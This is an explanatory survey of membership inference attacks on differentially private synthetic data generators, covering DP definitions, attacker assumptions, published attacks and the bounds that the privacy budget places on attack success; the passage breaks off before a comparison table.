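# Membership inference attacks against differentially private generative models: what the attacker assumes and how differential privacy bounds attack success

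## Synthetic data, differential privacy and the membership question

Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates a real dataset. A hospital, bank or census office that is not allowed to share its records can fit a model to them, draw new records from the model and publish those instead. The model is called the *generator*, and the new records make up the *synthetic dataset*. The synthetic dataset has the same columns as the original and roughly the same statistics, but no row is meant to describe a real person.

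In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record, the *target record*, was among those used to produce a synthetic data release. The main defence is *differential privacy* (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change what the data holder releases.

### Why membership matters

The attacker often already has the target's record and wants to learn whether it was in the data, which is sometimes sensitive in itself. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) uses the example of a cancer treatment centre that builds a prediction model from its patients' records. Anyone who can establish that Alice's record went into the model learns that Alice was a patient. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the example of addiction treatment programmes, where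 disclosing membership violates privacy even if no column holds sensitive information.

Membership inference predates generative models. Geneticists used to publish summary statistics from genome-wide association studies, which search many people's genomes for variants linked to a disease. Researchers then showed that someone who had a person's genome could tell from the published p-values whether that person had taken part, and the US National Institutes of Health removed the aggregate data from public websites, as *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) recounts. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) extended membership inference to trained models and narrowed the question to what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else in the population.

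*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) disputes that membership inference attacks measure privacy loss at all. Suppose everyone in the training data has lung cancer. In the usual experiment the non-members come from the same population and have lung cancer too, so an attacker who identifies the members learns only who landed in a random sample. The objection is fair for that experiment, but a neighbour who did not know that Alice was ill would learn it by identifying her as a member. Membership inference is also a general test of leakage. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, point out that if an attacker cannot tell whether a record was in the data, reconstructing the record from the release is also hard.

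### What differential privacy guarantees

A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Neighbouring datasets* are the same except for one record. M is the process that turns the raw data into the release, here by fitting a generator and sampling from it. The *privacy budget* ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, so that no output is more than e^ε times as likely with Alice's record as without it. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the cap applies in both directions. δ is a small additive allowance for rare outputs that break the cap. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, advise a δ smaller than one over the number of records, and they call an ε below 10 reasonable and an ε below 1 strong.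 The cap is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

A single count shows the definition at work. Say a registry wants to publish how many people in a town have pancreatic cancer, and the answer is 42 with Alice in the data and 41 without her. One record can move this count by at most 1, which is the count's *sensitivity*. The registry adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, with scale 1/ε. If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing the number t is (ε/2)·exp(−ε|t − c|). Dividing the density for c = 42 by the density for c = 41 gives

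exp(ε(|t − 41| − |t − 42|)).

The distances from t to 41 and to 42 differ by at most 1, so the ratio stays between e^−ε and e^ε for every output t, as the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0 requires.

With ε = 1, the published count is 42 or higher 50% of the time if Alice is in the data and 18% of the time if she is not. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 50% and 45%, but the standard deviation of the noise grows from 1.4 people to 14. The ratio between the two probabilities is the same even if the attacker knows the other 41 patients by name. Differential privacy deliberately assumes an attacker with this much knowledge, though real attackers usually know much less.

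Many generators use Gaussian (normal) noise instead. The ratio of the densities of two normal curves, one centred on 41 and the other on 42, grows without limit in the tails, so the guarantee needs δ. The standard formula sets the standard deviation at the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for ε below 1. For one count, this adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise becomes the better choice when the same person appears in many counts. If Alice adds 1 to each of k counts, the Gaussian noise on each count needs to grow only with √k, rather than with k as Laplace noise does.

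### Which datasets count as neighbours

Papers define "neighbouring" datasets in two ways, and a reported ε is hard to interpret without knowing which one is used. Under *addition or removal*, one dataset has one record that the other lacks. Under *replacement*, the datasets have equal size and differ in one record.

In a table that counts patients by town, removing Alice lowers one cell by 1. Replacing her with Bob, who lives elsewhere, lowers one cell and raises another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm that satisfies ε-DP for addition and removal satisfies only 2ε-DP for replacement. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a replacement guarantee as about twice as strong at the same ε. The two definitions also differ on the dataset's size, which is public under replacement but protected under addition or removal. Well-known generators differ in which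 definition they use. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) note in *What do you want from theory alone?* that PrivBayes satisfies the replacement version.

Both senses protect a record, which is the same as protecting a person only if each person has one row. Someone with two rows in a dataset released at ε = 1 has a guarantee closer to ε = 2.

### How budgets add up

An algorithm uses some of its privacy budget each time it reads the data. Under the simplest rule for *composition*, the budgets add, so releases at ε₁ and ε₂ use ε₁ + ε₂ together, and one hundred noisy counts at ε = 0.1 each use ε = 10. Advanced composition gives a tighter total for k releases at ε each, √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1), with a small extra δ′. With δ′ = 0.00001, the total for the hundred counts is about 5.85. Privacy accounting software for real generators uses even tighter methods.

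When releases concern separate groups of people, their total privacy loss is only the largest of their individual losses. For example, each person falls into exactly one cell of a table of counts by town, so if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, the whole table has the same privacy loss as a single cell.

### Two families of generators

The first family works from *marginals*. A marginal is a table of counts over one or a few columns: in the marginal over gender, birthplace and year of birth, one cell holds the number of men born in Paris in 1993. Generators of this kind select some marginals, measure them on the real data with added noise, estimate a probability distribution for whole records that agrees with the noisy counts as well as possible, and then sample records from it. The selection matters most, because no later step can recover a pattern that the algorithm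 never measured. Three generators recur in the literature on attacks:

- PrivBayes arranges the columns in a Bayesian network, in which each column depends on a few others, and measures the marginals that the network needs.
- MST measures every single column, plus pairs of columns. It chooses the pairs by linking all the columns into a tree along their strongest correlations.
- AIM proceeds in rounds. In each it looks for a marginal that the current model gets badly wrong, with extra weight on those the user cares about, measures it and refits. It stops when the budget runs out.

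PrivBayes and AIM choose their marginals based on the real data, and MST chooses its tree the same way, so these choices have to be randomized and use part of the privacy budget. All three methods also need columns with a fixed list of values, so ages or incomes have to be grouped into bins beforehand.

The second family consists of neural networks. Many are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake records while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator sees the real data, so the noise is needed only in its training. DPWGAN adds noise to the discriminator's gradients, the small corrections that each training record contributes to the network's parameters. At each training step, the algorithm computes each record's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, sums them and adds Gaussian noise in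 proportion to that length. The shrinking bounds the influence of one record on one step, and composition bounds the total privacy loss over thousands of steps.

PATE-GAN splits the real records into separate groups and trains a discriminator, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on whether a given record looks real, the algorithm adds noise to the tally, and a student discriminator trains only on the noisy results. Alice's record is in one group, so it can change only one teacher's vote. For free text, developers usually take a language model pretrained on public data, fine-tune it on the private documents with noised gradients, and sample new documents from it.

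*The Importance of Being Discrete* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmarks in which marginal-based generators, the older approach, are consistently more accurate than deep-learning ones at the same level of privacy, particularly on tables with fewer than 32 columns.

In both families, the algorithm adds noise while fitting the generator, and sampling happens afterwards. By the *post-processing* theorem, anything computed from the output of an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, without another look at the raw data, is itself (ε, δ)-DP. To prove this, let f be the further computation and T any set of its possible results. The result lands in T exactly when the DP algorithm's output lands in the set of outputs that f maps into T, and the definition of DP already bounds the probability of every set of outputs. If f is random, as sampling is, the same argument holds for each outcome of its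 random draws, and so on average. A guarantee proved for the generator therefore covers any number of synthetic tables sampled from it, and would hold even if the data holder published the generator's parameters.

### Releases with and without the guarantee

Synthetic data in general has no such guarantee. A GAN or diffusion model trained without noise can reproduce its training records or reflect them in subtler ways. Its output may leak little, but no theorem limits how much. Kulynych and colleagues connect this to Dinur and Nissim's 2003 result that an attacker who gets accurate enough answers to roughly as many simple questions as there are people in a dataset can reconstruct most of their secret values. A synthetic table that is faithful enough supplies those answers, even though its rows are artificial. Vendors are not always clear about this. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*,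 compared the privacy claims of seven commercial tools and rated only DataCebo's as offering a quantifiable DP guarantee.

Several public bodies have released data with a differential privacy guarantee. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Microdata* (2024) describes a file with a protected record for each of more than 331 million people. The Bureau prefers "privacy-protected" to "synthetic", though its *2020 Census Privacy-Protected Microdata File (PPMF)* page makes clear that the rows contain no actual census responses. In December 2022 the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) published a synthetic dataset based on the cases of over 17,000 trafficking victims. Its partner Microsoft had added DP to the software after an earlier release in September 2021. The concern there is that a trafficker, who already knows his victims' details, could learn which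 of them had reached an aid organization. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health released records of 165,915 births from 2014, at ε = 9.98, as *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) reports.

The argument for trusting these releases is that the synthetic dataset comes from an algorithm that satisfies DP. Any output of such an algorithm is nearly as likely without a given person's record as with it. This holds whatever else an attacker knows, so an attacker who studies the release can do little better than guess whether that person was in the data.

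How much better than guessing an attacker can do depends on ε, and at ε = 9.98 the cap on the ratio is above 21,000. The argument also holds only if the DP guarantee covers every step from the raw records to the published table. The Israeli team required DP for every step that touched the original data, including those that come before fitting a generator, which are easy to forget.

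## What the attacker sees and knows

Researchers measure how much better than guessing an attacker can do by playing the attack out as a game and repeating it many times. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, set up the game for synthetic releases, building on a similar one for location statistics in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017). An experimenter plays the data holder, and one round goes like this:

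1. The attacker picks a target record, say Alice's.
2. The experimenter draws n − 1 other records at random from the population.
3. The experimenter flips a fair coin. On heads, Alice's record joins the dataset. On tails, a random other person's record joins it.
4. The experimenter fits a generator to the n records, samples a synthetic dataset and hands it to the attacker.
5. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

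When the coin lands tails, somebody else takes Alice's place, so the dataset has n records either way. This matches the replacement definition of neighbouring datasets. If her place is left empty instead, the game matches the addition-or-removal definition. Annamalai and colleagues use whichever version fits the definition a generator satisfies.

### Measuring success

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is how often the attacker calls Alice a member when she is in the data. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is how often the attacker calls her a member when she is not. If a fair coin decides whether she is in the data, the attacker guesses right with probability ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the *advantage*, TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

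Most attacks, including all those in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), compute a score and call the target a member if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The *AUC*, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

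Both numbers can hide how reliably an attack identifies individual members. An attack that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members has an advantage of 0.10, and so does one that flags 10% of members and no non-members. The first attack's flags are little more reliable than a coin flip, but everyone the second flags was in the data. Many papers therefore also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 5%.

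The fair coin, which makes each candidate equally likely to be in or out of the training data, is also an assumption. A real attacker's candidates may be much less likely to be members. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, attacked synthetic text from differentially private generators and identified up to about 18% of the most exposed members at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, 78% of the attacker's accusations would be correct if half the candidates were members, but only 3.5% if one in a hundred were. The fair coin is still a sensible default. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games, that for a yes-or-no secret, the advantage measured at even odds bounds the advantage at any other odds.

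Small changes to the rules of the game can give an attacker an advantage without any information from the model. Salem and colleagues discuss a game in which the experimenter draws members from the dataset and non-members only from records outside it. Suppose half the population shares one identical record. That record is almost certainly in the dataset, so it almost never appears as a non-member. An attacker who ignores the model and calls only that record a member has an advantage of nearly 0.5.

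### Two versions of the game

In the game above, the experimenter redraws everyone except the target in each round, which makes it the *average-case* version. The inequality in the definition of differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so in the matching game the experimenter fixes one pair, D and D′, and shows the attacker both. The coin decides which dataset goes into the generator, and the attacker has to guess which one it was. Salem and colleagues call this game strong membership inference if the attacker knows the pair without choosing it. In the strictest form, which they call differential privacy distinguishability, the attacker also chooses the pair.

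The registry publishes its count of pancreatic cancer patients with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The true count is 42 with Alice and 41 without her. For an attacker who knows the other 41 patients, only the noise hides whether Alice is included. If the attacker calls her a member whenever the published number exceeds 41.5, the TPR is about 70% and the FPR about 30%, an advantage of 0.39.

In the average-case game, the other patients change from round to round. If the town has 10,000 other residents, each with a 0.41% chance of having the disease, the number of other patients has a standard deviation of 6.4. This variation mostly hides Alice's contribution of 1, so even the best attacker has an advantage of only about 0.06.

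If the registry publishes the count without noise, the attacker who knows the other patients wins every round, for an advantage of 1. The average-case advantage is still about 0.06, so for this one count it can't be used to distinguish a protected release from an unprotected one. Average-case attacks on whole synthetic tables often do better because a table reflects thousands of counts, but the attacker's uncertainty about everyone else still lowers the measured advantage.

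Redrawing the dataset also obscures the risk of a particular release. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on machine learning models with the dataset fixed, so that only the random starting point of training varied. They found that the usual method, which averages each record's risk over many datasets, labels many high-risk records as low-risk. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) orders such games from a random record in a random dataset to a fixed record in a fixed dataset. When the experimenter constructs a worst-case record and dataset, the game closely resembles the DP definition, which is why auditors use it.

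### What the attacker observes

A claim that synthetic data resists membership inference means little without a description of the attacker. Zhao and colleagues screened papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among the papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that used synthetic data, only a small minority supported their privacy statements with formal guarantees or attacks. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for attacking synthetic data, describes an attacker by separate settings, such as knowledge of the data and knowledge of the generator, which an evaluator can vary one at a time. Nearly all published attacks rely on the strong assumption that the attacker has the target's complete record.

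A *release-only attacker* sees the synthetic dataset. A *model-access attacker* also sees the fitted generator's parameters, which are the stored marginals for MST and the weights for a neural network. A *training-control attacker* can also interfere with the fitting, for example by replacing the target's gradient with one they designed.

Papers usually describe these attackers with labels such as "black-box", but they use the labels inconsistently. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synth-MIA* that some authors use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the generator, while others use it for one who knows everything except the generator's fitted parameters. In Salem and colleagues' survey, a black-box attacker is one who can query the trained model.

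The most realistic attacker sees only the released data. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, consider model access a minor danger because a data holder can prevent it by publishing only the data. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) leaves model-access attackers out of its tests for a similar reason.

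An attacker sees only the released synthetic data as long as the generator stays private. A data holder may give users more than a single release by letting them request extra synthetic records, or may put the model on users' own devices. Outside an audit, attackers control training even more rarely than they get this kind of access. The closest practical case is a contributor who plants crafted records in the training data.

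Membership inference is much harder for an attacker who sees only the release. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes this for synthetic text but shows that strong membership inference is still possible.

### What the attacker knows of the algorithm

An attacker who knows which algorithm the data holder used can run it on other data and study how it behaves. Houssiau and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know nothing about the generator, those who know the algorithm but are unsure of its settings, and those who can run it exactly as the data holder did.

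Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, assume the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. Their attacker uses this knowledge to run the generator about 50 times on other data and see which marginals it tends to measure, then looks for signs of the target only in those marginals. The attack is about as successful as attacks that need several hundred complete synthetic datasets, but it takes minutes instead of days.

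Ward and colleagues instead assume the attacker doesn't know which generator produced the data. Their example is an insurer that has a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and wants to know whether a new applicant's record was used to make it. They argue that a data holder can defeat attacks that rely on knowing the algorithm by withholding its details, and that the best practice is to disclose as little as possible. *Finding Connections* (2026), which attacks synthetic databases made of several linked tables, likewise gives its attacker only the released data and the database's schema, on the grounds that data holders rarely publish more.

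It is fair to assume that a typical attacker today does not know which generator was used, but keeping it secret is a weak defence because the name is easy to leak and there are few popular generators to try. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking an ε, since they need to know which algorithm it belongs to, how the data holder added up the budget, and which definition of neighbouring datasets applies. The DP inequality compares the output probabilities of a fixed algorithm M, and it holds even when the attacker knows M in full. Only the random draws of the noise have to stay secret.

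### What the attacker knows of the data

In Stadler and colleagues' experiments, the release-only attacker has a reference dataset of 10,000 records from the same population as the 1,000 private records. Such *auxiliary data* is a standard assumption. *ReMIA* (2026) includes it in the common attack setting, along with the target, the synthetic data and the untrained generator.

A generator may produce unusually many records around one value because it has overfitted to a training record there, or because many people in the population have that value. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that the attacker cannot tell which from the synthetic data alone, but can by comparing it with auxiliary data, meaning real records from the same population.

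Researchers disagree about whether real attackers have reference data. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that a data holder controls its own records but not whether someone acquires similar ones elsewhere, and *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* lists public records, social media and past data breaches as sources. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, reply that medical and financial datasets, the main candidates for synthetic release, are often specific to one region or disease, with no reference data available. They add that the question matters legally because, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether data is anonymous depends on the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify people.

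Guépin and colleagues then tested how much an attacker loses without auxiliary data. They used two non-private generators, Synthpop and BayNet, on British and American census data, with 1,000 private records at a time. For each dataset they attacked ten records that lay far from their nearest neighbours. All their attackers knew which fitting procedure the data holder had used and trained *shadow models*, copies of the generator fitted with and without the target, to learn what membership looks like. The attackers differed in where they got the other records for those copies:

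- With auxiliary data from the real population, the attacker guessed right about 77% of the time.
- With no real data but the ability to draw extra records from the data holder's generator, accuracy was 65.5%.
- With only the published table, the attacker fitted a second generator to it and drew practice records from that. Accuracy was 62.8%.

The corresponding advantages are about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.26, so losing the auxiliary data roughly halves the advantage. Part of the loss comes from what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If Alice was in the original data, the synthetic records already carry a trace of her, so the attacker's copies that are meant to exclude her still contain that trace. When Guépin and colleagues removed the problem by giving the attacker synthetic records from a generator trained without the target's record, accuracy rose to 85.8%, above the level with real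 auxiliary data. A real attacker cannot do this, but the result suggests that the weaker attackers have room to improve.

These generators had no DP guarantee, and the paper left DP generators to future work. Sun and colleagues give some evidence on DP generators, though for text rather than tables. They compared an attacker who had only the release, one who also had auxiliary documents, and one who could also run the generation pipeline. The extra knowledge mostly changed which method of scoring the target worked best and had little effect on how much leaked.

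### Is it fair to assume the attacker knows every other record?

Differential privacy allows the attacker to know every record except the target's. This is far more than auxiliary data, and *Statistical Privacy* (2025) objects that real attackers mostly know less. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the typical attacker as knowing some of the data, such as their own record, and defines privacy relative to that partial knowledge. Under such a definition, a registry could publish its count with little or no added noise, because the attacker's uncertainty about the other patients already hides Alice.

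*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) accepts that such complete and accurate knowledge is unrealistic, but argues that a guarantee should not depend on attackers lacking it. An assumption about what attackers know can become false after the release, and the data holder cannot take the release back. Suppose the registry publishes its exact count of 42, reasoning that nobody could list the other patients. Two years later, a breach at the local hospital exposes 41 of their names. Anyone with that list knows that one patient is missing from it, and can work out whether that patient is Alice by ruling out other candidates. If the registry had added noise at ε = 1, the attacker's advantage after the breach would be only the 0.39 computed above.

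An assumption that limits what the attacker knows can also fail when the data holder makes later releases, because each one gives attackers more information about the same people. The most convenient assumption, that the records are independent draws from a known distribution, implies that the attacker knows only general facts about the population.

Protection against the all-knowing attacker also covers everyone who knows less, which takes only a short proof. Let R be the other records, which the attacker does not know. The DP inequality holds for each possible R:

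Pr[M(R with Alice) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ.

An attacker who is uncertain about R assigns a probability to each possible R. Averaging both sides of the inequality with these probabilities leaves the factor e^ε and the allowance δ unchanged, because neither depends on R. The proof needs the coin flip to be independent of R, as it is in the game. A bound against an uninformed attacker does not carry over to an informed one in the same way. In the exact count example, the uninformed attacker had an advantage of 0.06 and the informed attacker had an advantage of 1. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) extends the protection to any prior beliefs an attacker has about the whole dataset.

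There is a convincing case for assuming an all-knowing attacker when defining the privacy guarantee, but weaker attackers give a better estimate of present-day risk. Data holders run into difficulty when they want both the guarantee and a realistic estimate. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* observes that deployed systems often have an ε of 10 or more, and that people informally justify this by saying the worst case is unrealistic. This justification relies on the same assumption about attackers' ignorance that differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

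### Who picks the target

Salem and colleagues distinguish three ways to choose the target record. If the experimenter draws it at random, the result describes the average person's risk. If it is fixed in advance, the result describes the risk for that record. If the attacker chooses it, the result describes the worst case, because a good attacker will choose the record that is easiest to detect.

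Letting the attacker choose the target makes more sense from the data holder's side than from the attacker's, because anyone in the dataset could be a target and a guarantee that covers only typical people leaves the rest unprotected. From the attacker's side it looks unrealistic, since an insurer checking an applicant, for example, does not get to choose the target. Sun and colleagues make the group from which targets are drawn an explicit setting of the game, so that they can compare unusual records, records with rare labels and random records under otherwise identical rules.

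### Published attacks side by side

The table lists the assumptions behind several attacks and audits. Results from different rows are hard to compare directly because the attackers differ in more than one respect.

| Attack or audit | Observes | Knows of the algorithm | Knows of the data | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | Release | Training algorithm and dataset sizes | Reference sample from the population | Five random records and five outliers |
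| van Breugel and colleagues | Release | Nothing | Reference sample | Random records |
| Ward and colleagues | Release | Nothing | Nothing, or a reference sample | Training records and held-out ones |
| Guépin and colleagues, with queries | Release and extra samples from the generator | Fitting procedure | Nothing | Records far from their neighbours |
| Guépin and colleagues, release alone | Release | Fitting procedure | Nothing | Records far from their neighbours |
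| Golob and colleagues | Release | Algorithm and settings | A population table that includes the training data | Random records |
| Sun and colleagues | Release | Nothing, or use of the whole pipeline | Nothing, or auxiliary documents | Unusual, rare-label or random records |
| Houssiau and colleagues, test of MST | Release | Algorithm and settings | Every record but one | One fixed record |
| Annamalai and colleagues, release-only | Release | Algorithm | Both neighbouring datasets | Attacker's choice |
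| Annamalai and colleagues, model access | Release and fitted generator | Algorithm | Both neighbouring datasets | Attacker's choice |
| Annamalai and colleagues, training control | Release, generator and training steps | Algorithm | Both neighbouring datasets | Attacker's choice |

Golob and colleagues give the attacker unusually generous auxiliary data, a population table that includes the private records. The attacker has to find out which of its records the data holder used. In Houssiau and colleagues' test of MST, the attacker knew the other 499 records and the budget was a loose ε = 10, but the best attack reached an AUC of only 0.70 because the attacker saw only the release.

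### What a release-only test leaves out

The DP proof applies to the fitted generator, so the guarantee covers an attacker with access to the model. For neural generators trained with noised gradients, it also covers an attacker who sees every noisy update or chooses the target's gradient, because the algorithm caps each gradient's length and the privacy budget includes every training step.

An attacker who sees only the released synthetic table learns less than one who sees the generator's parameters. Suppose a generator fitted to 1,000 real records gives some cell a probability of 4.2%, and the data holder samples 1,000 synthetic rows from it. The number of rows in that cell will vary around 42 with a standard deviation of 6.3, while one real record shifts the expected number by about 1. An attacker who reads the parameters sees the 4.2% itself, without this sampling error.

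A release-only attack tests less than the data holder promised to protect. It may fail because the guarantee holds, or because sampling error hides a leak in the generator that a later publication would expose. Annamalai and colleagues audited MST at ε = 4 and detected almost no leakage with release-only attacks, but a model-access attack found leakage not far below the permitted level. They note that many software libraries still evaluate DP synthetic data with simple release-only attacks.

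Houssiau and colleagues expect that a published table is usually safer than its ε implies, because sampling adds randomness that is left out of the privacy proof. This extra protection lasts only while the generator stays private, and it shrinks with each additional batch of synthetic records released.

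## How the privacy budget caps the attacker's success

Differential privacy limits the success of every attack, even those not yet invented, because its definition covers every possible set of outputs. This limit holds only if M includes every step that reads the raw data, including preprocessing.

### From the definition to a limit

Fix two neighbouring datasets, D with Alice's record and D′ without it. After seeing a release, the attacker either calls Alice a member or doesn't. Let S be the set of releases that lead the attacker to call her a member. The probability that M(D) lands in S is then the TPR, and the probability that M(D′) lands in S is the FPR. With those names, the definition of DP reads

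TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with the datasets swapped, and for the releases outside S. The attacker correctly clears Alice with probability 1 − FPR when she is absent and wrongly clears her with probability 1 − TPR when she is present, so

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Now add the two inequalities, writing A for the advantage, TPR − FPR. The left sides sum to 1 + A and the right sides to e^ε(1 − A) + 2δ. Solving for A gives

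A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) derived the limit this way in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. The limit applies directly to the fixed-pair game and, by the averaging argument above, to the average-case game with independently drawn records. If a fair coin decides whether Alice is in the data, an attacker with advantage A has accuracy (1 + A)/2, which for δ = 0 is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

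At ε = 1, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.46 and the accuracy at most 73%. The attack on the registry's count with Laplace noise came fairly close, with an advantage of 0.39. An attacker could reach the limit exactly if the registry instead published one bit stating whether Alice is in the data, where the bit is true with probability 73% and false with probability 27%. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, so this release satisfies DP at ε = 1, and an attacker who believes the bit has an advantage of 0.46. Therefore, no limit that depends only on ε can be lower.

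Conversely, if every attack on every neighbouring pair obeys the two inequalities, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-DP, according to a theorem quoted in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022). Privacy audits look for an attack that breaks either inequality, since one is enough to refute a claimed ε.

### Two older limits

Papers still quote two looser limits, each derived from only one of the inequalities. One starts from TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, which holds when δ = 0. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives A = TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR, and since FPR is at most 1, A ≤ e^ε − 1. Yeom and colleagues proved this limit in 2018. It is uninformative once ε exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because the limit is then above 1, the advantage of a perfect attack.

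Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, rearranged the same inequality to bound the FPR from below. With δ included, FPR ≥ e^−ε(TPR − δ), so A ≤ (1 − e^−ε) · TPR + δe^−ε. Setting the TPR to its maximum of 1 gives

A ≤ 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε.

The limit 1 − e^−ε never exceeds 1, but it is too loose because it allows an attack that the mirror inequality rules out. At ε = 1, that attack identifies every member and wrongly flags only 37% of non-members. Under the mirror inequality, an attacker who identifies every member must also flag all non-members except for a share of at most δ. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (Ünsal, 2024) also derives 1 − e^−ε, using information theory, but describes (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) as the tightest published limit.

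The table gives all three limits for δ = 0, along with the highest accuracy on balanced guesses and the highest TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^−ε | Highest advantage | Highest accuracy | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | none | 0.63 | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | none | 0.86 | 0.76 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | none | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% | 55% |
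| 10 | none | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 99.995% | 99.996% |

The last column is the smaller of e^ε · FPR and 1 − e^−ε · (1 − FPR), one from each inequality. It shows protection that the advantage alone does not. At ε = 4, an attack could be 98% accurate, but an attack that wrongly flags only 1% of non-members can catch at most 55% of members.

At ε = 10 the formula gives no useful protection by any of these measures. Israel's birth records, at ε = 9.98, are effectively at this level, and the guarantees for many machine learning models are not much stronger. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues call ε ≈ 4 a common choice in practice and note that it cannot rule out membership inference, although models trained at such budgets withstand many practical attacks.

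### Why the true limit is often lower

Part of the gap comes from ε itself, which is an upper bound that depends on how carefully someone added up the budget. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with noised gradients and computed its ε in several ways. At one noise setting, simple addition of the budgets gave ε = 8,421 and a modern accounting method gave ε = 10 for the same model with the same leakage.

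The rest of the gap comes from summarizing an algorithm by one (ε, δ) pair. The full description is its *trade-off curve*, which gives the lowest share of members an attack can miss at each FPR, and therefore the highest TPR it can reach. An (ε, δ) pair limits the TPR with two straight lines that meet at a corner, and the advantage formula gives the advantage at that corner. The highest TPR that the algorithm allows at the same FPR can be far lower.

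*Gaussian DP* describes the curve for Gaussian noise. Suppose the registry publishes its count with noise of standard deviation 9.7, the amount the standard formula gives for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The attacker must then tell a normal distribution centred on 42 from one centred on 41. Dividing by 9.7 gives two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by μ = 1/9.7, or about 0.10. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, no attack does better than the best test between two such distributions with means μ apart.

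The test is simple enough to work out. The attacker sees a single number x, drawn around 0 if Alice is absent and around μ if she is present. Larger values of x favour membership, so the best rule calls her a member when x exceeds some threshold t. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then FPR = Φ(−t) and TPR = Φ(μ − t), and eliminating t gives the curve

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

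The advantage is largest at t = μ/2, halfway between the means, where it equals 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. For the registry's count, the maximum is 0.04, while the (ε, δ) formula gives 0.24.

Several releases with Gaussian DP parameters μ₁, μ₂ and so on together satisfy Gaussian DP with μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). If Alice appears in 100 counts, each released with μ = 0.10, the total is μ = 1.0.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the μ of a Gaussian mechanism that just meets a given (ε, δ). The next table uses its values for δ = 0.00001 to compare the limits on the attacker's success that follow from describing the same algorithm by (ε, δ) and by μ.

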